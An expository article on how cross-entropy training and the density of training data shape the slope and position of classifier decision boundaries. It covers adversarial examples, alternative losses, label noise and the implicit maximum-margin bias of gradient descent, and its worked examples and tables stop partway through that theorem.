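# Cross-entropy training, data density and the fragility of decision boundaries

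## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the explanation under test

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers usually set the weights by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct class of each training example. The resulting networks are accurate on new inputs of the same kind as the training data, but they are fragile. A change too small for a person to notice can make the network assign an image to a different class, often with high confidence. Researchers have known this about deep networks since 2013 and still disagree about the cause.

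One proposed cause of fragile decision boundaries is that the loss determines the classifier only where there are training data. Elsewhere the boundary can run anywhere, including very close to real inputs. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) argued this most directly in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, attributing adversarial examples to the loss together with training data that vary in only a few directions.

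### Logits, confidence and the boundary

For each input x, a classifier with k classes computes k raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z_k. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k))

The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, and its confidence is the probability it gives that class, whether or not the class is right. Cross-entropy on one example is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits (logit gaps). The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie, and the margin of a data point is its distance to the nearest point on that boundary.

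A two-dimensional example shows most of what can go wrong. Inputs are pairs (x₁, x₂), and the training set has one point of class A at (1, 0) and one of class B at (−1, 0). Let the logit for A be 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the logit for B be 0. At (1, 0) the logit gap is 3, and softmax gives class A a probability of 95.3%. The boundary is the slanted line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. Its nearest point to (1, 0) is (0.64, −0.48), so the margin is 0.6.

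Replacing the 4 with a 0 leaves the logits, confidence and loss at both training points unchanged, because both points have x₂ = 0. Any loss computed from the outputs at these two points is therefore the same for both classifiers. But the boundary becomes the vertical line x₁ = 0, and the margin grows to 1.

### Three things called "sharp"

The literature uses "sharp" and "flat" for at least three quantities, and none of them is the margin.

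In the oldest usage, a solution is sharp if the loss surface curves steeply around it as a function of the weights, so that small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. The second usage refers to how quickly the loss rises as the input image changes, with the weights held fixed. The third refers to the boundary slope, which is how quickly the predicted probability changes as an input crosses the decision boundary.

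The small example shows how these quantities differ. The table gives each one for the vertical boundary, the slanted boundary, and the slanted boundary with every logit multiplied by ten.

| Quantity, for the training point (1, 0) | Vertical: 3x₁ | Slanted: 3x₁ + 4x₂ | Slanted, logits × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.049 | 0.049 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Curvature of the loss in the weights (trace of the Hessian) | 0.090 | 0.090 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
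| Steepness of the loss in the input | 0.14 | 0.24 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Boundary slope (probability per unit distance) | 0.75 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Margin | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the logits by ten makes the boundary slope ten times steeper but leaves the boundary where it was, so an attacker has to move the input exactly as far as before. It also makes the loss almost perfectly flat at the training point, both in the weights and in the input, because the classifier is now nearly certain there. An argument that cross-entropy produces fragile classifiers because it produces steep boundaries therefore needs a separate reason why the boundary should move.

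People connect curvature in the weights with robustness to changes in the input because, in a linear model, the weights multiply the input, so a proportional change to either has the same effect. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tried to extend this argument to deep networks. They showed that, for the last layer, the trace of the Hessian on one example is the sum over classes of p_j(1 − p_j), multiplied by the squared length of the features entering that layer. The first factor is close to zero whenever the network is confident, even if it is wrong, and they found that attacked images often end up in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

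Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, raised two further problems. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves all predictions unchanged but can arbitrarily increase the widely used flatness measure that Walter and colleagues rely on. The robustness guarantee they derived from this measure also omits the slope of the loss at individual examples, which training brings to zero only on average. In Opazo's counterexample, the loss rises more than 210 times as much as the guarantee allows. Flatness in the weights is therefore weak evidence of either a large or a small margin.

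### Adversarial examples, PGD and robust accuracy

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. They framed the search for one as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest change r that makes the classifier give x + r a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The length of the shortest r across all wrong labels is in effect the margin. Nobody can compute the margin exactly for a deep network, so an attack gives only an upper bound on it.

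These changes cause errors far more reliably than random noise does, even when the noise is much larger. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues brought a small network's accuracy to zero with changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random noise of standard deviation 1, which made the digits hardly readable, the network still classified 51% correctly. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured the same contrast on two-class problems from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, up to five times as large as the successful attack, and fewer than 3% of the images yielded even one error. They also proved that for a point near a flat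 boundary, the chance that random noise of fixed size carries it across shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The usual way to hit it on purpose is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The attacker first fixes a set of allowed changes, typically all those that alter no pixel value by more than some ε. Starting from a random point in that set, the attack repeats one step:

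x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) )

Here L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input, α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. Despite its name, the procedure increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests, but does not prove, that gradient methods cannot find inputs with much higher loss.

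Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within a stated size of change, so testing with only weak attacks can overstate a classifier's robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images (adversarial training), with changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

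An attack can also fail because it has no usable gradient, a problem called gradient masking. In the last column of the table, the loss has a slope of 5 × 10⁻¹² at the training point. A computer may round this to zero, leaving a gradient attack nothing to follow even though the boundary is no further away. *RobustBench*, a standardised benchmark, guards against gradient masking by using AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, and by inviting attacks tailored to particular defences. On its leaderboard as of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The runner-up had scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a tailored attack reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

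Ordinary networks do far worse. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured changes to images by Euclidean length, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 95% accuracy to 51% at a length of 0.1, to 2% at 0.25 and to zero at 0.5. A length of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by about two steps on the 0–255 scale. An adversarially trained network of the same design was still 65% accurate at that length. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and reports that the robust models are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

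### The data manifold

In the small example, the data vary along x₁ and not at all along x₂. Real images are somewhat like this. An image with 3,072 random pixel values looks like static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers usually assume that photographs lie on or near a set of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. A change that points away from this set is called off-manifold.

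In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) use principal component analysis to estimate roughly how low the data's dimension is. This method finds the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most and ranks them. For CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions hold 90% of the variance and 216 hold 95%. For MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions hold 90% and 153 hold 95%.

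It is easy to read too much into these numbers. The remaining 5% of CIFAR-10's variance is spread over 2,856 directions, so the typical variation in one of them is about one sixteenth of that in a leading direction. That is small but not zero, and adversarial changes are small too. Some theorems about off-manifold fragility assume directions with no variation at all, as in the example, where the training data don't constrain the coefficient of x₂. With a little variation, the data constrain that coefficient weakly, and how weakly depends on the loss and on how long training runs. Principal components also describe a flat subspace, whereas the real manifold is presumably curved.

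### Pockets and linearity

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, so rare that a test set never contains one, yet so densely scattered that there is one near every input, as there is a rational number near every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that although one can write down a classifier that behaves this way, the explanation doesn't show why training would produce one.

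The geometry also differed from the guess. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues found 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close, with the distance growing slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. That looks like a broad nearby surface and is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets. The other half of the guess could still be right, since natural images might almost never enter a region even if it is broad.

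Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to linearity instead. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m. Changing every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the logit by εmn. The shift grows with n even though each pixel changes by only ε. They turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, and with ε = 0.25 it made a network mislabel 89.4% of MNIST test images at an average confidence of 97.6%. On this view, one adversarial example often fools several networks because they have learned similar weights.

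Later evidence is less favorable to the strict version of the linearity explanation. Networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) are exactly linear within each of many small regions. If linearity fully explained adversarial examples, an image and its adversarial counterpart should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The argument also takes the network's weights as given and shows only how far they let an attacker move the output. In the small example, it explains why a coefficient of 4 is dangerous but not why the coefficient should be 4 rather than 0.

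### The explanation as four links

The sparse-data explanation is an attempt to fill that gap. It is a chain, and each link could fail while the others hold.

1. **Cross-entropy pushes unevenly.** It pushes hard on confident errors and hardly at all on confident correct answers. Once the training points have comfortable logit gaps, little force remains to improve the classifier, whatever the margin happens to be.
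2. **Sparse data leave the classifier undetermined.** Where there are few or no training points, many different functions have almost the same training loss.
3. **The boundary ends up close to the data in unexplored directions.** This does not follow from the second link. An undetermined boundary could just as well be far away, so something else has to bring it near, such as the random weights from which training starts. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, drew the resulting picture: a boundary that clings to the manifold instead of cutting cleanly across it.
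4. **Attacks find those directions.** If so, successful perturbations should point largely off the manifold. Even in the small example the shortest route to the boundary is mixed, going 0.48 along the empty direction and 0.36 along the one that separates the classes.

Only the first link concerns cross-entropy in particular. The second holds for any loss that adds up terms from the training examples. Squared error at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), for example, does not depend on the coefficient of x₂ either. So if the last three links were enough to produce the fragility, switching to another loss of that kind would not remove it, and the cause would be the data or the starting weights. For Nar and colleagues' explanation to hold, cross-entropy must also leave a smaller margin than some other loss would leave on the same data.

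## How cross-entropy treats confident and uncertain errors

Take two classes, and let z be the logit gap in favour of the correct one, meaning its logit minus the other's. Softmax gives the correct class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the cross-entropy is

L = −log p = log(1 + e^(−z))

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in proportion to the slope of this loss. Because dp/dz = p(1 − p), the slope and the curvature are

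dL/dz = −(1/p) · p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

d²L/dz² = p(1 − p)

The slope is negative, so training raises z. We call the slope's size, 1 − p, the example's pull on the logit gap. The curvature is how fast this pull changes with z.

| Probability of the correct class, p | Logit gap z | Loss | Pull | Curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
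| 0.1 | −2.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The confident error in the last row (p = 0.001) has ten times the loss of the toss-up at p = 0.5, but its gradient with respect to z is only twice as large. The loss grows without limit as an error becomes more confident, while the size of the gradient never exceeds 1, so the common claim that cross-entropy punishes confident errors without limit is true only of the loss. When z is very negative, the loss is almost exactly −z, a straight line. When z is large and positive, the gradient shrinks exponentially, and it takes about 100 correct examples at p = 0.99 to match the gradient of one error at p = 0.001.

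The curvature of the loss is greatest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If a training step raises z by 1, the gradient's magnitude falls from 0.5 to 0.27 for the toss-up, from 0.999 to 0.997 for the confident error, and from 0.01 to 0.004 for the confident success. The loss is nearly linear in both confident cases, but steep for the error and almost flat for the success, so curvature alone does not distinguish them.

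To see how lopsided this is, suppose a single example moves its own logit gap z at a speed equal to its pull. Then z + e^z grows at a constant rate. Getting from p = 0.001 to p = 0.5 takes about 8 units of time, from 0.5 to 0.99 another 103, and from 0.99 to 0.999 another 902. These times are only illustrative because real examples share weights. They do support the first link of the sparse-data explanation, with the qualification that the pull never reaches zero and the logit gap keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time.

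In a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −(1 − p) times the input x. The loss therefore affects only the gradient's size, and the input determines its direction. In the earlier example, the gradient points along x₁, so training never changes the coefficient of x₂.

### Several classes and the last layer

With k classes, training raises the correct logit with strength 1 − p_y and lowers each wrong logit with a strength equal to that class's predicted probability. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits form the matrix diag(p) − pp^T, which has p_j(1 − p_j) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j off the diagonal.

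A network's last layer computes the logits as Wφ, where φ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the input. The trace given earlier comes from a closed form that Walter and colleagues derived for this layer's Hessian on one example:

H = (diag(p) − pp^T) ⊗ φφ^T

The symbol ⊗ means each entry of the first matrix multiplies a full copy of the second. The curvature is therefore the product of one factor that depends on the probabilities and another that depends on the features.

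The probability factor is largest when the classes share the probability evenly. With three classes, its trace is 0.67 for an even split and 0.004 for the probabilities (0.998, 0.001, 0.001). The factor doesn't depend on which label is correct. With the second set of probabilities, the loss is 0.002 if the first class is correct and 6.9 if the second is, but the Hessian is the same in both cases.

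The feature factor has curvature only along φ, and the amount is the squared length of φ. Changing the weights in a direction perpendicular to φ doesn't change this example's logits, so its loss stays the same. If the features of a whole training set span only a few directions, the training loss is therefore exactly flat in every direction perpendicular to all of them.

Walter and colleagues also argued that in a ReLU network the last layer determines the curvature everywhere, because each earlier layer inherits its Hessian from the one above. That works for each layer's weights taken on their own. The second derivatives that mix weights from two layers contain the slope of the loss as well. The smallest example is a network with one weight in each of two layers, z = abx, where

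∂²L/∂a∂b = p(1 − p) · abx² − (1 − p) · x

Both terms vanish for a confident success, but the second term is close to −x for a confident error. A confident error is therefore flat in the last layer but not in the network as a whole.

### Other losses, compared by their pull

Several other losses are in use, and the same two-class calculation works for each:

- **Mean absolute error** adds up the distances between the predicted probabilities and the label written as zeros and a one. Up to a constant factor it is 1 − p.
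- **Squared error on probabilities** is (1 − p)², again up to a factor.
- **Hinge loss**, familiar from support vector machines, is max(0, 1 − z).
- **Squared error on the logit gap** is (1 − z)², which treats classification as regression towards a target of 1.
- **Focal loss** is (1 − p)^γ · (−log p). It reduces the weight of examples that the classifier already gets right, and engineers use it when some classes are much rarer than others.
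- **Generalised cross-entropy** is (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals mean absolute error at q = 1.

| Pull on the logit gap | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.000003 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Hinge loss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error on the logit gap | −7.2 | 2 | 6.4 | 15.8 |
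| Squared error on probabilities | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.0099 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.008 |

The losses differ most on confident errors. Cross-entropy, focal loss and hinge loss keep pulling with a strength of about 1, and squared error on the logit gap pulls harder the worse the error gets. Squared error on probabilities and mean absolute error nearly let go. (Mean absolute error is 1 − p, which is the size of cross-entropy's pull, so its own pull, p(1 − p), equals cross-entropy's curvature.)

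Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, wrote the slope of each loss as a multiple of the slope of p, the correct class's probability. This gives cross-entropy a weight of 1/p and mean absolute error a weight of 1, and they concluded that mean absolute error treats every example equally. The conclusion does not follow, because the slope of p already contains the factor p(1 − p). Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, showed that for any loss that depends only on p, the slope in the logits is a direction common to all such losses, multiplied by a weight. The weight is 1 − p for cross-entropy, p^q(1 − p) for generalised cross-entropy and p(1 − p) for mean absolute error, which therefore emphasises examples of middling difficulty.

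The column at p = 0.99 matters more for judging whether cross-entropy is to blame for fragile boundaries. Other losses also pull weakly, or not at all, on confident correct answers. Hinge loss stops pulling once z reaches 1, which corresponds to p = 0.73. At p = 0.99, squared error on probabilities pulls 50 times less than cross-entropy, and focal loss over 3,000 times less. Only squared error on the logit gap, among the losses in the table, pulls strongly there, and it pulls towards a smaller gap. If boundaries were fragile simply because the loss has little effect once the training points are right, most of the alternatives should produce boundaries at least as fragile as those from cross-entropy.

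### Mislabelled points

All these losses depend only on the logits and the training label, so a wrong label has the same effect as an error by the network. A loss that keeps correcting confident errors therefore also keeps fitting the network to annotation mistakes. For example, if an annotator labels a cat "dog" and the network correctly gives "dog" a probability of 0.001, the cross-entropy gradient on the "dog" logit has a magnitude of 0.999 and pushes the network towards the wrong label.

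Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, found a condition under which the mistakes do no harm. Call a loss symmetric if its sum over all k possible labels is a constant C, whatever the network outputs. Mean absolute error qualifies, since the terms 1 − p_j always add up to k − 1. Cross-entropy does not, and its sum has no upper limit. Now let a share η of the labels be wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. If R is the expected loss with correct labels, the expected loss with noisy ones is

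(1 − η) · R + η/(k − 1) · (C − R) = constant + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) · R

As long as η is below (k − 1)/k, which is 90% with ten classes, the factor in front of R is positive, so the same classifier minimises both.

Their experiments supported this, though unevenly. At a noise rate of 60% on MNIST, accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell from 99.4% to 58.9% with cross-entropy and from 99.2% to 98.0% with mean absolute error. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 78.1% to 30.8% with cross-entropy and from 78.1% to 53.3% with mean absolute error. Squared error on probabilities did about as well as mean absolute error on the images. On a set of newswire texts, however, it reached 40.8%, below cross-entropy's 46.7%, so a gradient that shrinks on confident errors is not enough by itself.

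The theorem compares minimisers but doesn't establish whether training reaches them. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with mean absolute error on clean labels from CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Its best accuracy over 2,000 passes through the data was 38.3%, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. In Ou and Zhang's comparison, also on clean labels, mean absolute error ended at 9.9% on CIFAR-100 and cross-entropy at 71.0%, though the two losses were only a percentage point apart on CIFAR-10.

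The number of classes explains this. An untrained network gives each of k classes a probability of roughly 1/k, so the initial gradient from mean absolute error is about 0.09 for ten classes, 0.01 for 100 and 0.001 for 1,000. With many classes, every example initially resembles a confident error and produces almost no gradient.

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy as a compromise and mostly used q = 0.7. The table gives their test accuracies (%) from the pass with the best validation accuracy.

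| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error | Generalised cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 40%, spread evenly | 81.9 | 67.0 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 80%, spread evenly | 53.8 | 38.6 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40%, spread evenly | 48.2 | 9.0 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 40%, between similar classes | 80.1 | 45.5 | 76.7 |

The exception is the last row, where the wrong labels swapped cats with dogs or turned deer into horses, and the compromise did worse than plain cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu suspected that the network becomes confident in the wrong labels when classes are this similar, so a weight based on p no longer distinguishes them from correct ones.

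The compromise also fails with more classes. *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2023) tested it on WebVision, a collection of over a million web images in 1,000 classes, and got 13.3% accuracy, against 62.6% for cross-entropy. Recalculating q for 1,000 classes, so that the initial pull matched a setting known to work, raised accuracy to 64.9%. The paper also tried adding a constant to the correct class's logit during training, so that training starts where the loss still has some pull. On CIFAR-100 with no added noise, a constant of 3 raised the accuracy of training with mean absolute error from 6.8% to 76.5%, slightly above cross-entropy. But restoring the pull also made the model fit wrong labels again. At 40% noise, the same constant gave 44.2%, below cross-entropy's 46.5%, while a constant of 1.5 gave 55.7%.

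A loss can also tolerate confident errors without reducing their influence. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) studies the "unhinged" loss, which with two classes is −z/2, and proves that under mild conditions it is the only convex loss that is symmetric. Its gradient with respect to z has magnitude 0.5 at every p. Correctly labelled examples therefore keep their influence throughout training, and mislabelled ones do not outweigh them. The gradient of a convex loss never weakens as an error gets worse, so a loss that reduces the influence of confident errors cannot be convex.

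*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) keeps convexity in a different way, by replacing softmax with a formula matched to q. On CIFAR-100 with 40% label noise, this version reached 52.7% accuracy, against 51.4% for the ordinary generalised loss and 42.3% for cross-entropy. On clean labels, all three were within half a point. The pull calculated from the paper's formulas, with two classes and q of about 0.7, is 0.88 for an error at p = 0.001 and 0.21 for a correct answer at p = 0.99. One such error therefore has the pull of about four such correct answers, compared with 100 under cross-entropy.

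Tolerance of label noise therefore seems to depend on how strongly mislabelled points influence training relative to correctly labelled ones. Ou and Zhang reached much the same conclusion from training runs. They also found that changing only the schedule of step sizes could make cross-entropy look tolerant of noise and make supposedly tolerant losses fail, so the result doesn't depend on the loss alone. These findings concern wrong labels in training, not whether any of these losses moves the decision boundary away from real inputs.

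### The minimiser with unlimited data

Cross-entropy's pull never quite stops, which makes it tempting to conclude that the loss itself demands overconfidence. With unlimited data it does not. Suppose that at some input the true probability of class A is t, and let p now be the probability the classifier gives to A. The expected loss is

−t · log p − (1 − t) · log(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to A's logit gap is p − t. Examples of A pull one way with total strength t(1 − p), examples of B pull the other way with strength (1 − t)p, and the two balance exactly when p = t. The minimising logit gap is the true log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)). Statisticians call a loss with this property proper.

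Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, set this beside two alternatives. Squared error on the raw score leads to a score of 2t − 1, from which one can recover t. Hinge loss leads to +1 or −1, depending only on which class is likelier, so the score is the same for t = 0.6 and t = 0.9. Most of the other losses give a probability, but often not the true one:

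| Probability at the minimum | True probability 0.6 | True probability 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Squared error on probabilities | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.999 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 |

The focal-loss row agrees with a theorem in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020). Apart from a few special cases, such as exact ties, the minimiser of focal loss understates the top class's true probability whenever its own confidence is above 0.5. The minimiser of generalised cross-entropy overstates that probability, because it multiplies the true log-odds by 1/(1 − q). The minimiser of mean absolute error gives the top class a probability of 1. Ghosh and colleagues stated that this minimiser equals the true probabilities,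 but they measured the distance to those probabilities, whereas training uses the distance to labels. Generalised cross-entropy and mean absolute error tolerate label noise by discounting the minority of labels at each input, but those labels may be genuine.

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, yet many networks trained with it are overconfident, partly because a training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label. The observed frequency of that label is 100%, which corresponds to infinite log-odds. A network flexible enough to fit every photograph separately can therefore always lower its training loss by becoming more confident, even where the label was partly luck. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain why newer networks often give reliable probabilities, while older image classifiers, which fitted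 small datasets perfectly, did not. The newer networks train on so much data that lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the loss on new inputs. The paper offers this as a plausible account and does not prove it for real networks.

A model can also be too rigid to match the true probabilities. In one example, inputs of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and inputs of the other between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the true probability of each class is exactly 0.5, and outside that range the class is certain. Logistic regression's log-odds must change at a constant rate along the line, so even with unlimited data it gives one class a higher probability almost everywhere between −1 and 1, where the two are equally likely.

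The same reasoning applies to noisy labels. With ten classes and 40% of the labels wrong, spread evenly over the other classes, cross-entropy's minimiser gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.044, so it still makes the right prediction. For a flexible network, the damage therefore comes from having limited data and fitting the labels one by one. In Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments, a cross-entropy network at first gave wrong labels low probabilities, which rose only later, as its test accuracy fell.

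Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved that a classifier whose expected cross-entropy is within ε of the minimum has an error rate at most √(2ε) above the lowest achievable, provided the family of classifiers is rich enough. If ε is 0.0002, for example, the error rate is at most two percentage points above the lowest achievable. Both the cross-entropy and the error rate are averages over naturally occurring inputs, so the guarantee does not cover inputs that never occur naturally.

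## How data density sets the slope and position of a boundary

With unlimited data, the classifier that minimises cross-entropy gives the true log-odds at every input. Real training sets are finite, so the loss constrains the classifier tightly only where there are many points. A few examples with one or two weights show what happens where the data are dense, where they are missing, and where one class greatly outnumbers the other.

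### Dense, overlapping classes

A simple classifier divides the input space into cells and gives every point in a cell the same logit gap z in favour of the positive class. If 700 of the 1,000 training points in a cell are positive, cross-entropy is lowest at z = ln(700/300) = 0.85, where the predicted probability p of the positive class is 0.7. Each point adds p(1 − p) = 0.21 to the curvature of the total loss, so the 1,000 points add 210. The standard error of z, its typical error due to chance, is 1/√210, or about 0.07.

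With 7 positive points out of 10, the fitted logit gap is again 0.85, but the standard error is 0.69. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 2.2, so 10 points are too few to tell which class is more likely, or which side of the boundary the cell belongs on.

If a cell at x = 1 has 70% positive points and one at x = −1 has 30%, fitting the score wx + b gives w = 0.85 and b = 0. The boundary is then at x = 0, where the predicted probability has a slope of w/4 = 0.21 per unit of distance. The standard error of the boundary's position is about 0.06 with 1,000 points per cell and 0.58 with ten. Denser data therefore determine the position more precisely, while the slope reflects how gradually the share of positive points changes with x.

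When all 3 points are positive, the loss is 3 · log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit gap. This loss keeps falling as z grows, so no finite z minimises it. Yet three points would all be positive 34% of the time even if the true probability of a positive were 0.7. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) proves more generally that logistic regression never attains its minimum loss on separable data. The fitted confidence then depends on when training stops, or on any penalty on large weights.

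### An empty gap

Take one positive point at +1 and one negative point at −1, with the score wx. Both points have a logit gap of w, so the average loss is log(1 + e^(−w)). Gradient descent with small steps follows

dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w)

where t is the number of steps times the step size. Starting from w = 0, this gives w + e^w = 1 + t, so w soon grows like ln t.

| Training time | w | Loss | Boundary slope | Boundary |
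| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 3.5 | 0 |

The boundary slope increases without limit, while the boundary stays at 0 and the margin stays at 1. The slope here depends on the length of training and the width of the gap, not on how the classes mix. After 1,000 units of time, the slope is 2.8 if the points are at ±0.5 and 1.0 if they are at ±2.

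w stops growing if the classes overlap even slightly. If one label in a hundred at each location were flipped, w would settle at ln 99 ≈ 4.6 and the slope at the boundary at 1.15.

### Unequal sampling

Suppose there are N positive points at +1 and still only one negative point at −1, with the score wx + b. The logit gap is u = w + b for each positive point and v = w − b for the lone negative one. Gradient descent on the summed loss gives

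du/dt = 2N/(1 + e^u) and dv/dt = 2/(1 + e^v)

so u approaches ln(2Nt) and v approaches ln(2t). Half their difference is b, which therefore tends to ½ ln N. The boundary is where wx + b = 0, at x = −b/w, or about −(ln N)/(2w). For N = 1,000, b tends to 3.45:

| Training time | w | b | Boundary | Margin of the lone point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.4 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 6.9 | 3.5 | −0.51 | 0.49 |
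| 1,000 | 11.1 | 3.5 | −0.31 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.0 | 3.5 | −0.19 | 0.81 |

When w is 6.9, the boundary is halfway between the middle of the gap and the lone point. Because b has stopped growing, the boundary drifts back to the middle as w increases, but w grows only with the logarithm of training time. Moving the boundary from −0.5 to −0.25 takes about 1,000 times as much training, and moving it on to −0.125 takes a million times as much as that.

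All this happens without training errors. After one unit of time, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99.95% for the positive points and 69% for the lone point. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) describes a similar order in a more general model, where training typically improves performance on the majority class first and may then take very long to improve it on the minority class.

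Giving the lone point more weight in the loss has the same effect as adding copies of it, so it changes b but not the eventual boundary. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), classifiers trained on separable synthetic data moved toward the same boundary regardless of the class weights. Logistic regression had still not reached it after 10,000 passes through the data, and its boundary still depended on the weights.

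### The maximum-margin theorem

These small cases follow a general rule. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier turns its weights towards the direction with the widest margin. They assumed that:

- the data are linearly separable;
- the loss is smooth and always decreasing, and its slope does not vanish on very confident errors;
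- the slope shrinks exponentially as the logit gap grows, as it does for logistic loss;
- the step size is fixed and small enough.

From any starting weights, the weight vector after t steps is then

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

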